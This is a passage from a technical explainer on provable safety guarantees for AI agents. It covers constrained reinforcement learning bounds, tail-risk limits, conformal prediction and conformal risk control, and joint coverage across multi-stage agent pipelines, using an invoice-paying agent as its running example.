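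A safety margin improves the proven bound on total violation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, train against a stricter limit and relax the margin slowly, in proportion to t^(−1/6) at episode t. Total violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors, even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. They also prove that with suitable fixed settings and enough episodes, the latest policy is fully within the limit. In exchange, the method loses reward, which can add up to about T^(5/6) over T episodes, compared with √T for methods that guarantee only an average policy. In their experiments, they multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative, so the near-zero violations they report come from a far smaller margin than the proof requires.

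These three algorithms are for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends the √K rate without cancellation to larger problems whose dynamics are linear in known features. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) obtains a similar rate for randomly varying constraints even when no policy stays strictly under the limit. Neither result covers neural-network policies in general.

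No algorithm can stay within the limit in every episode if it starts with no knowledge of the environment. As Müller and colleagues explain, it has no evidence that an action is unsafe until it has tried that action. A guarantee that covers every training episode therefore needs extra information, such as a policy already known to be safe.

### What strict feasibility costs in samples

Even when violations during learning don't matter, a final policy that meets the limit exactly can need far more data than one that almost meets it. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study an algorithm with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. With S states and A actions, and a reward within ε of the best, the required number of samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

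relaxed (the cost may exceed the limit by ε): SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

strict (no excess): SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²]

Here ζ is the distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without constraints. For the strict figure, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of 1/[(1 − γ)²ζ²] in the worst case.

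Suppose γ is 0.99, each step has a cost of at most 1 and the limit is 25. If some policy has zero cost, ζ is 25 and the factor is 16. If the lowest cost of any policy is 24, ζ is 1 and the factor is 10,000. An agent that can safely decline to act is therefore much easier to constrain than one whose every option has some cost.

When an agent learns from its own runs, the sample bound is also higher for strict feasibility than for relaxed feasibility. For runs of H steps, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds of SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, which is larger by a factor of H²/ζ².

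Strict feasibility constrains only the expected cost. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture policy, and an even mixture of two policies with expected costs of 0 and 50 is strictly feasible at a limit of 25.

### Rare harm and limits on the tail

A policy can meet an average cost limit and still cause rare disasters, like the invoice agent that loses 10,000 dollars in one run out of a thousand. If 98% of a policy's runs cost 5 and 2% cost 1,000, its expected cost is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9, so it doesn't violate a limit of 25 under either definition. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that the optimal solution to a CMDP may be this kind of mixture, in which many overcautious runs balance occasional catastrophes.

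One response is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. For a chosen share q of runs, it is

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + (1/q) · E[max(0, X − ν)] },

where X is the total cost of a run. If the CVaR for the worst 5% is at most 25, then no more than 5% of runs can cost over 25, because otherwise the worst 5% would average more than 25. *TRC* (2023) puts a CVaR limit into a trust-region method like CPO. Estimating the tail takes more data, since a batch of 50 runs contains only two or three from the worst 5%.

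Moghimi and Ávila Pires constrain the expected excess over a budget b:

E[ max(0, X − b) ] ≤ 0

Here, a run under budget counts as having zero excess, so it cannot offset a run over budget. Taken literally, the constraint requires the total cost to stay within b with probability 1. But no policy can have an excess below zero, so Slater's condition fails, and the algorithm allows a small positive tolerance instead.

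Three invented policies show how these measures differ when the limit and the budget are both 25.

| Policy | Average cost | CVaR, worst 5% | Expected excess over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of runs cost 5, 2% cost 1,000 | 24.9 | 403 | 19.5 |
| Every run costs 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 99.9% of runs cost 0, 0.1% cost 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.975 |

The last policy meets a CVaR limit of 25 even though one run in a thousand is a disaster. It fails the excess condition unless the tolerance is about 1 or more.

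Moghimi and Ávila Pires train a policy that takes the cost accumulated so far as an input, and they use a Lagrange multiplier to penalise cost above the budget. In one simulated driving task with a budget of 25, 9.4% of the policy's runs exceeded the budget, compared with 36.4% for a version that limited only the average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say their method lacks theoretical analysis. An earlier theorem shows that dynamic programming can find the best policy for a fixed multiplier, but they have no guarantee for the full algorithm, which learns the multiplier and uses neural networks.

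### Limits at every step and in every run

Some harms, such as collisions, need a limit on the cost at every step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a CMDP with such limits a state-wise constrained MDP.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the expected value of the highest step cost in a run. It adds the highest cost so far to the state and records each increase. If the steps cost 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the increases are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 5. Existing methods can limit the expected value of such a sum. However, the expected maximum can be low even if some runs contain a very high-cost step. If one run in a hundred contains a step that costs 100 and all other steps cost 0, the expected maximum is only 1. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore aims to satisfy the limit with high probability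 instead of in expectation.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to the agent's state. This budget starts at d and changes at each step to (z − C)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty, so any policy with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability 1. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

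Computers can't train with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite one, n. They prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. For any fixed n, however, the optimal policy may still risk exceeding the cost limit. If a shortcut gains 2 units of reward and carries a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is only 1, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut.

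### Staying within the limit during training

Lyapunov methods, which come from control theory, break the limit on a whole run into conditions on single states. The Lyapunov function assigns every state s an allowance B(s) for the cost still to come. A new policy must satisfy

E[ C(s, a, s′) + γB(s′) ] ≤ B(s) in every state, with B(s₀) ≤ d.

Applying the condition to s₀ and then to each later state shows that the policy's expected total cost is at most B(s₀), and therefore at most d. Each condition is linear in the policy's action probabilities.

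Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to construct a Lyapunov function and use it to keep policies safe during training, though the limit is still on expected total cost. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the construction needs a starting policy that already meets the limit. Approximation also matters in practice. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) tested other methods that were supposed to be safe during training and found many violations. Some of these methods nearly complied, which it attributed to the recovery rule they apply after going over the limit.

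The trust region can also exclude unsafe policies. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that becomes infinite when a policy's expected cost reaches the limit, so a trust region of finite size contains only safe policies. With δ = 0.01 and the paper's barrier, an update can raise expected cost by about 0.3 units when it is 5 units below the limit, but only by about 0.1 when it is half a unit below, so the policy approaches the limit in smaller steps.

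If the algorithm could solve this update exactly and started from a safe policy, every later policy would also be safe. But the barrier depends on the new policy's true cost, which is unknown before the policy runs. The practical version instead uses the same prediction of that cost as CPO, based on the old policy's states. Milosevic and colleagues prove a worst-case bound of the same form as CPO's, with a smaller δ because the barrier uses up part of the trust region. Errors can still push the policy over the limit. The algorithm then minimises cost until the policy is back under the limit, by a margin of 20% in their experiments.

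### What none of the proofs check

Like CPO, all these methods limit only what the designer records as cost. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* states that people define the constraints that specify safe behaviour. Even a limit that holds with probability 1 does not cover harm that people left out of those constraints.

A bound on recorded cost limits actual harm only if the difference between them is also bounded. If harm exceeds recorded cost by at most 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted total harm can exceed the discounted recorded cost by up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. For a cost limit of 25, expected harm could then reach 35. The 0.1 has to come from outside the training method, for example from people who review a sample of runs for harm that the cost function missed.

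## The proof behind conformal prediction

The coverage proof for conformal prediction is much shorter than the proofs for constrained training, which depend on how changing the policy alters the states an agent reaches. The coverage proof uses only the rank of one score among the others, so it holds however accurate the model is.

### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. For n calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate α, it has four steps:

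1. Train the model and choose a nonconformity score, using other data.
2. Compute the score of the right answer in each calibration case.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get k. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, or infinity if k is larger than n.
4. For a new case, include every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the company calibrates its supplier model on 100 invoices with α = 0.1. Then 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score.

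An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate answer to every new case.

### Why the ranks guarantee coverage

Suppose staff later identify the new invoice's true supplier and add its score to the other 100. If the 101 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. It is therefore among the lowest 91 with probability 91/101, or about 90.1%.

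The algorithm has to set its threshold without the new score, but this makes no difference. If the new score is at or below the 91st smallest calibration score, at most 90 calibration scores are lower, so its rank among all 101 is at most 91. If it is above the threshold, at least 91 calibration scores are lower, so its rank is at least 92. The set therefore contains the true supplier exactly when the new score is among the lowest 91. In general,

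P(right answer is in the prediction set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The algorithm uses n + 1 instead of n to count the new case. With the 90th smallest score as the threshold, coverage would be 90/101, or 89.1%, just under the target.

The proof requires the scores to be exchangeable. Exchangeable invoices have exchangeable scores only if the same fixed rule scores all of them. If the calibration invoices were also in the training data, the model would probably fit them better than new ones, and the threshold would be too low. Choosing a model can cause the same problem. The guarantee no longer holds if the company picks the better of two models on the calibration set and then reuses it to compute the threshold, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise.

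### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90.1% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a company may calibrate once and use the same threshold for thousands of invoices. The threshold's long-run coverage is then a fixed number that depends on which 100 invoices the company drew for calibration.

For independent draws and continuous scores, this number follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For each calibration score, there is some probability that a new invoice's true supplier scores lower. These probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A threshold's coverage is the probability that corresponds to it, so the company's coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

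For the 100 invoices, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of 0.030. About 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% give coverage below 85%. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, but the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage.

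To guard against an unrepresentative calibration set, the company can use the 97th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 91st. Coverage is then at least 90% for about 99% of calibration sets. The higher threshold also makes the prediction sets larger and raises average coverage to 96%. Ren and colleagues make this kind of adjustment for their robot, using 400 calibration scenarios and accepting a 1% chance that coverage falls below the target.

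The Beta result needs independent draws, not just exchangeability. Even with independent draws, full conformal prediction can have coverage far below the target on some data sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, when data sets are large and inputs are continuous, the fraction of data sets with zero coverage is close to α. Average coverage still meets the target because coverage on the other data sets is high enough to compensate.

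### The smallest usable calibration set

For a 1% failure rate, k is 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 98 calibration cases, k is 99, which exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set lists every supplier on file. With 99 cases, k is still 99, and the threshold is the highest calibration score. For a failure rate α, a finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for a 10% failure rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

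Ninety-nine calibration cases are enough for the guarantee, but coverage still varies considerably from one calibration set to another. It follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution, so it is below 98% with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. Roughly one calibration set in seven therefore gives more than twice the tolerated failure rate.

### The upper bound and tied scores

If no two scores are equal, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage is at most

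1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

or about 91% for 100 invoices and a 90% target. The method therefore doesn't reach its target by overshooting it.

Tied scores break this upper bound. Suppose the model outputs confidence only in steps of 0.1. Of the 100 calibration scores, 88 are at most 0.2, the next 8 are all 0.3, and the rest are higher. The 91st smallest score is 0.3, but a threshold of 0.3 covers all eight tied cases, making 96 calibration cases instead of 91. The lower bound still holds, because ties can only add answers to the set. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually skip this step.

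### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats every miss as equally bad. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to losses that can take intermediate values. If a component of the invoice agent flags suspicious lines for a clerk, the loss for an invoice could be the share of its wrong lines that the component fails to flag, from 0 to 1.

A setting λ controls how cautious the component is, and a higher λ means that it flags more lines. Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration invoice i at that setting. The method requires a monotone loss, which here means that raising λ can never increase the loss on any invoice. Flagging extra lines cannot cause the component to miss more wrong ones, so the loss in this example qualifies. The loss must also have a known maximum B and be at most α at the most cautious setting. Calibration then chooses λ̂, the smallest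 λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the guarantee is

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

The term B is the highest possible loss, used in place of the new invoice's unknown loss. With 99 calibration invoices, a maximum loss of 1 and a 5% limit, the calibration losses may add up to at most 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4, an average of about 4.04%.

Suppose the company already knew the new invoice's loss at every setting. It could then choose λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 invoices is at most α. By exchangeability, the new invoice is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is also at most α. The real calibration replaces the new invoice's loss with B, which is at least as large, so λ̂ is never below λ*. Because the loss is monotone, the expected loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ*, and so is at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise,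 the algorithm reduces to split conformal prediction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. They set a 10% limit on the expected share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test images, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the limit, but a spread that large means many individual splits exceeded it.

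The proof fails if the loss is not monotone. For example, the share of flagged lines that are actually correct can rise or fall as the component flags more lines. Calibration may then choose a setting whose loss is low on the calibration cases only by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the component very conservative unless the original loss is nearly monotone.

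*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotonicity makes the calibration stable, and stability bounds the risk. Stability means roughly that adding or removing one case has little effect on the calibrated setting. A loss that isn't monotone can therefore still have a guarantee if the calibration is stable for another reason. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) independently developed a variant that relies on both stability and smooth losses.

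### Harm per proposed and per executed action

An agent may propose many actions but execute only those that a filter accepts. If the loss is 1 when an action is both harmful and executed, conformal risk control limits the average of this loss over all proposed actions. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 payments, executes 1,000 of them, and 100 of those go to the wrong account. Harm per proposed action is 100/10,000 = 1%, while harm per executed action is 100/1,000 = 10%. In general,

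harm per executed action = harm per proposed action / share of actions executed.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for agents that operate mobile phones. Its equations bound harm per proposed action. But the paper also claims that setting α to 0.01 ensures that on average no more than 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful, which is a bound on harm per executed action. The equations support that claim only if the agent executes nearly everything it proposes.

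In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) define harm per proposed action and harm per executed action, and provide a method for limiting each. They recommend limiting harm per proposed action when there is a fixed budget for total harm. For example, at α = 0.01, an agent that proposes 1,000 payments will make at most 10 wrong ones on average, however many it executes. But if it executes only a few, those few may be quite risky. Harm per executed action is the better measure when the agent should execute only low-risk actions.

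To bound harm per proposed action, the method computes a number e ≥ 0 for each case such that the expected value of L × e is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. The agent acts only if e is at least 1/α. Whenever it acts, α × e is at least 1, so L is at most α × L × e. The expected loss per proposed action is therefore at most α.

Bai and Jin limit harm per executed action by processing cases in batches, building on statistical methods that limit the share of false discoveries. Their guarantee holds on average over batches, and a batch with no executed actions counts as zero harm. For large batches, the guarantee is close to a limit on the expected loss given that the agent acts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) also targets the risk among accepted cases, using one threshold to accept cases and another to set the size of their prediction sets.

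### Why per-case coverage is out of reach

A company would want 90% coverage for each individual invoice. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee this with useful prediction sets unless it makes assumptions about the data distribution. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the true distribution with one that is almost identical.

For any invoice x and any supplier y on file, however implausible, we can define the altered world so that one invoice in a million is an exact copy of x and its true supplier is y. Because inputs vary continuously, x has no chance of appearing in any other way, so the right answer for x in this world is always y. A method with 90% coverage for every input in every possible world must therefore include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time.

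But 100 calibration invoices from the altered world have only about a 0.01% chance of including a copy of x. Without a copy, they look like 100 invoices from the real world. The method must therefore include y at least 89.99% of the time in the real world too. Making the copies rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like. Since y could be any supplier, every supplier on file must be in the set at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data would do as well by listing every supplier with probability 90% and none otherwise. When the answer is a number, such as an amount due, the prediction interval must have infinite length at least 90% of the time.

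Although real invoices do not strictly vary continuously, the same one almost never appears twice. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes work that further assumes the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. Coverage for each input can then approach the target as the amount of data grows.

If the company defines the groups before calibration and sets a separate threshold for each, the ranking argument applies within each group. Every group then has at least 90% coverage on average, though coverage for individual cases within a group may be lower.

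If only 10 of the 100 invoices come from new suppliers, the threshold for that group at a 90% target is the highest of its 10 scores, and the standard deviation of the group's coverage is about 8 percentage points. Ten cases are too few for a 95% target, so the threshold is infinite.

Groups can also be defined by the right answer. Suppose a component labels invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and 1% are fraudulent. Sets that contain only "genuine" have 99% coverage but miss every fraud. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that gives each label its own threshold, computed from the calibration cases with that true label. This gives 90% coverage among fraudulent invoices too, but it needs at least 9 of them for calibration, which means collecting about 900 invoices in all.

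### Open-ended answers

The algorithm scores every candidate answer, which is easy for a list of suppliers but impossible for free text. If a supplier asks why a payment is late, the agent could write countless replies. A common solution is to sample several answers from the language model and treat those as the candidates.

Many sampled answers mean the same thing in different words, so some methods cluster them by meaning. A cluster's nonconformity score could be one minus its share of the samples. If the cause given is a missing purchase order in 12 of 20 answers and a wrong bank code in 5, those clusters score 0.4 and 0.75. With 20 samples the score can take only 20 values, so ties are common and coverage may be well above the target.

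Scores of this kind do not require access to the model's internal probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, found that methods without this access tended to have smaller coverage errors and smaller sets than methods with it, particularly for open-ended text.

Sampling limits the guarantee, because a set can contain only answers that the model has produced. Suppose the samples include a right answer for 80% of questions. If the company calibrates only on those questions, the guarantee applies only to new questions whose samples also include a right answer. With 90% coverage on those, the sets contain a right answer for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all questions. The company can't tell in advance which new questions the guarantee covers.

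The company could instead keep every question in the calibration set and assign an infinite score when no sample is right. About 20 of the 100 calibration scores would then be infinite, including the 91st smallest, so the prediction set would have to include every possible text. If the prediction set can contain only these samples, no threshold can raise coverage above 80%.

More samples can raise that ceiling. If each sample independently has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right 88% of the time with 20 samples and 99.5% of the time with 50. But more samples don't help with questions the model never answers correctly.

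Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by adding "an option not listed here" to the robot's generated options. This option is correct whenever none of the others is, so the guarantee covers every scenario. When the added option is the correct choice, a person has to supply the missing action.

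## Proofs of coverage across several steps

Split conformal prediction bounds how often one prediction set omits the right answer. The invoice agent needs three such sets in the same run, for the invoice amount, the supplier and the account to pay. A run has joint coverage only if all three sets contain the right answers.

### From stages to runs

If each of three stages has 90% coverage, joint coverage is 72.9% when misses are independent, but it can be anywhere from 70% to 90% when they are dependent. Checking each stage separately cannot determine the joint coverage, because every stage has 90% coverage throughout that range.

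For two stages, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relation

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the stages' success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At 90% each, the result is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 85.5%.

Multiplication is always correct if each factor takes the earlier stages into account:

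P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1 right) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2 right)

If each of these three factors were at least 90%, joint coverage would be at least 72.9%, however the stages depend on one another. But ordinary calibration guarantees 90% coverage over all runs, not over the runs in which earlier stages succeeded. Estimating the later factors also takes many runs, because only runs without an earlier miss can be used. If each step misses in 10% of the remaining runs, about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without a miss.

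In some tasks, errors cluster. Lin and colleagues tracked two language models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that a step was more likely to succeed after an error-free start. Multiplying the success rates of the steps therefore underestimated the share of runs without errors beyond the first few steps. On chains of questions, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions.

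### The union bound

Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the events that the sets for the amount, the supplier and the account miss. The union bound, also called the Bonferroni bound, is

P(any miss) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃).

A run with misses at two stages counts once towards the chance of any miss but twice towards the sum of the stages' miss rates, so the sum is always at least as large as the chance of any miss. To keep that chance at or below α, the company can therefore calibrate each of K stages at a failure rate of α/K. With three stages and α = 0.1, each stage has a failure rate of 3.33%, or 96.7% coverage.

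The bound holds under any dependence between stages, but how conservative it is depends on how the misses are correlated. If misses are independent, joint coverage is the product of the three stages' coverage, about 90.3%, so the bound is nearly tight. If all the misses come from blurred scans that make all three stages miss together, joint coverage is 96.7%, and the company could have used lower thresholds and smaller sets. A pipeline fails if any stage misses, so it is better for the misses to fall on the same runs. Correlated misses would be harmful in a system with backups, which fails only if every component fails.

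Splitting α also requires more calibration data. A finite threshold at a failure rate of α/K needs at least K/α − 1 cases. For α = 0.1, this is 9 cases for one stage, 29 for three and 199 for twenty.

The stages can have different failure rates, as long as the rates add up to α. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a pipeline that retrieves passages and then has a language model answer a question from them. It searches for the split of α between the two stages that gives the smallest final sets. The search uses 300 questions, and the final thresholds are set on a separate 300, because choosing the split on the calibration data would break exchangeability.

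The coverage guarantee for TRAQ's answering stage applies when that stage receives the right passage, but in use nobody knows which retrieved passage is right. The union bound does not solve this problem, so TRAQ runs the stage on every passage in the first prediction set and pools the answers. The pool contains a right answer whenever the first set contains the right passage and the answer set for that passage contains a right answer. This proof assumes that the right passage is among those retrieved and that the model's samples include a right answer. In its experiments, TRAQ retrieved 20 passages, drew 30 samples for each, and used only questions that met both conditions.

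Running every branch takes far more computation in longer pipelines. If each stage keeps two candidates for every input, the third stage runs four times and the tenth runs 512 times.

### One threshold for the largest score

Another approach gives all stages the same threshold q. Every score is at or below q exactly when the largest score is:

s₁ ≤ q, s₂ ≤ q and s₃ ≤ q ⟺ max(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≤ q

The company can therefore record the largest of the three right-answer scores for each past invoice and calibrate as if the pipeline had a single stage. If whole runs are exchangeable, their largest scores are too, however the scores within a run depend on one another, so the ranking argument for one stage still applies. Joint coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

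Here is a small example with nine past invoices and an 80% target.

| Invoice | Amount | Supplier | Account | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
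| 9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With n = 9, we get (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest value in the last column, which is 0.70. Only invoice 8 exceeds it. For a new invoice, the chance that all three sets contain the right answer is 8/10.

If the company instead calibrated each stage separately at 80%, the thresholds would be 0.30 for the amount, 0.60 for the supplier and 0.50 for the account. Each stage would miss a different invoice (7, 8 and 6 respectively), so only six of the nine would have joint coverage. The union bound requires a failure rate of 6.67% per stage, which requires at least 14 calibration invoices. With nine, the thresholds are infinite and every set includes every candidate.

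With enough data for both methods, the shared threshold is never higher than the union bound's highest threshold on the same runs. This is because at most a share α of runs exceed at least one of the union bound's thresholds, so at most that share exceed the highest one. The prediction set at the hardest stage is therefore never larger than under the union bound.

The shared threshold may be too loose for an easy stage, however. No true amount in the table scores above 0.40, but the shared threshold of 0.70 also admits a misreading with a score of 0.65. This problem is worst when the stages' scores are on different scales. The company can reduce it by converting each stage's scores to percentiles, and the proof still holds if the conversion rule is fixed on separate data. Kotte applied the method to language pipelines in May 2026 under the name PASC, and acknowledges that the union bound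 can match or exceed PASC's coverage when α is large, such as 0.20.

### Calibrating a robot's whole run

Ren and colleagues had already reduced joint coverage to a maximum score in 2023, in a robot planner called KnowNo. At each step, a language model assigns a confidence to several possible actions. Ren and colleagues give a whole run the lowest confidence that the model assigned to the correct action at any step. This corresponds to the largest nonconformity score, since that score is one minus the confidence. Their theorem covers every step of a run, although Kotte presents PASC as the first such reduction and writes that KnowNo does not handle joint coverage across stages.

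Calibration produces a set of complete action sequences, but a robot has to act at step 1 before it sees step 2. A sequence belongs to the set exactly when each of its actions has a confidence of at least 1 − q, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step, using only what it has observed so far. The sequences it would allow this way are the same as those in the set.

This does not work for every way of scoring a run. If the threshold applied to the average score, a doubtful action at step 1 might be acceptable only if the later steps turned out to be easy, which the robot could not know when it had to choose that action.

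Because the robot's actions affect what it sees next, Ren and colleagues calibrate on runs in which every earlier step was correct. Suppose every prediction set in a new run contains the correct action. At step 1, the robot takes that action if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise asks a person, who chooses it. The robot then reaches the same situation as it would in a run with correct actions, and the same argument applies at step 2. If a set omits the correct action, the robot may enter situations unlike any in the calibration data, but the run already counts as a failure. The chance of failure is therefore no higher than the chance that a set omits the correct action in a correctly executed run, which calibration limits to α.

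The theorem treats whole tasks as independent draws, each consisting of an environment, an instruction and a goal. Steps within a task may depend on one another, but the mix of tasks must stay the same. If all the calibration tasks have three steps, the theorem does not cover tasks with ten, because more steps tend to raise the largest score.

Ordinary logs of the agent's own runs are not suitable calibration data, because after its first mistake they contain situations that would not have arisen in a correct run. To collect suitable data, the company needs people to correct the agent during the run or to set up the right situation at each step.

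The person the robot asks must also answer correctly. If people get 2% of answers wrong and the robot asks five questions per run, human error can raise the failure rate by up to 10 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the robot's text input describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses.

Often several actions are acceptable, such as fetching either of two drinks. Ren and colleagues then calibrate on the acceptable action with the highest confidence at each step. When the robot asks for help, the person must choose the acceptable action that the model ranks highest, because another acceptable choice could lead to a sequence of situations that calibration did not cover.

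The event covered also depends on how the score is defined. Kotte states the theorem for scores of the true answers, but the scores described for the language pipeline use the model's confidence in its own top answers. With those scores, the theorem covers the event that the model is sufficiently confident at every stage, so a confident wrong answer would count as covered.

### Stages from different makers

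The maximum-score method needs all stages' scores on the same runs. A company that buys its three components from different makers may have a coverage guarantee for each but no access to the scores. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (August 2026) addresses this situation. Its method leaves the thresholds and prediction sets unchanged and uses an audit to establish how often the complete chain misses. Staff determine the right answers in a sample of runs and record which stages missed.

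Each maker's guarantee applies only to inputs like those used for calibration. If a maker calibrated the supplier stage on clean text, errors from the invoice reader may raise that stage's miss rate. Auditing the working chain avoids this problem because it measures each stage on the inputs it actually receives. The audit's results also apply to the particular chain in use, whereas a marginal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets.

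For two stages with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact risk is

P(any miss) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂,

where q₁₂ is the share of runs in which both miss. If each stage misses in 5% of runs and both miss in 2%, the risk is 8%, compared with 10% under the union bound.

With three stages, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps can underestimate the risk. If the stages all miss in the same 5% of runs and in no others, the calculation gives 15% − 15% = 0, although the true risk is 5%. In general, this calculation gives only a lower bound on the risk, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

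The spanning-tree bound subtracts fewer overlaps. It links all K stages through K − 1 pairs without forming a loop and subtracts only the overlaps of those pairs. If the links are amount–supplier and supplier–account, the bound is

P(any miss) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − q₁₂ − q₂₃.

The bound follows from counting the runs with a miss one stage at a time. Runs with a miss at the amount stage contribute p₁. Runs with a miss at the supplier stage but not the amount stage add p₂ − q₁₂. Runs that miss only at the account stage are among those that miss there but not at the supplier stage, so they add at most p₃ − q₂₃. In the example where all three stages miss together, the bound gives 15% − 10% = 5%, the exact share of runs with a miss.

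The inequality comes from a 1976 paper by D. Hunter. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* adds a guarantee for finite audits by using upper confidence limits for the miss rates and lower confidence limits for the overlaps. The company can choose the links with the largest overlaps after seeing the audit data, because the limits hold for all stages and pairs at once.

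Finding rare overlaps takes a large audit. If two stages each miss in 5% of runs, independently of each other, both miss in 0.25% of runs. The company then needs about 1,200 audited runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss. If it finds none, the lower limit on the overlap is zero, and the audit cannot give a tighter bound than the sum of the miss rates.

Proving that the risk is below a target is a different and often harder problem. Suppose the true risk is 8% and the company wants a 95% chance that the audit will show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 10%. By the paper's formulas, about 15,000 runs are enough, and any method needs at least about 600.

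If the audit records all stages on the same runs, the spanning-tree bound is unnecessary. The company can count the runs with any miss and compute one upper confidence limit, which is generally tighter than combining separate limits for each stage and pair. The tree is useful when different audits cover different pairs of stages, so nobody has a complete record. If the raw scores are also available, the paper recommends the maximum-score method.

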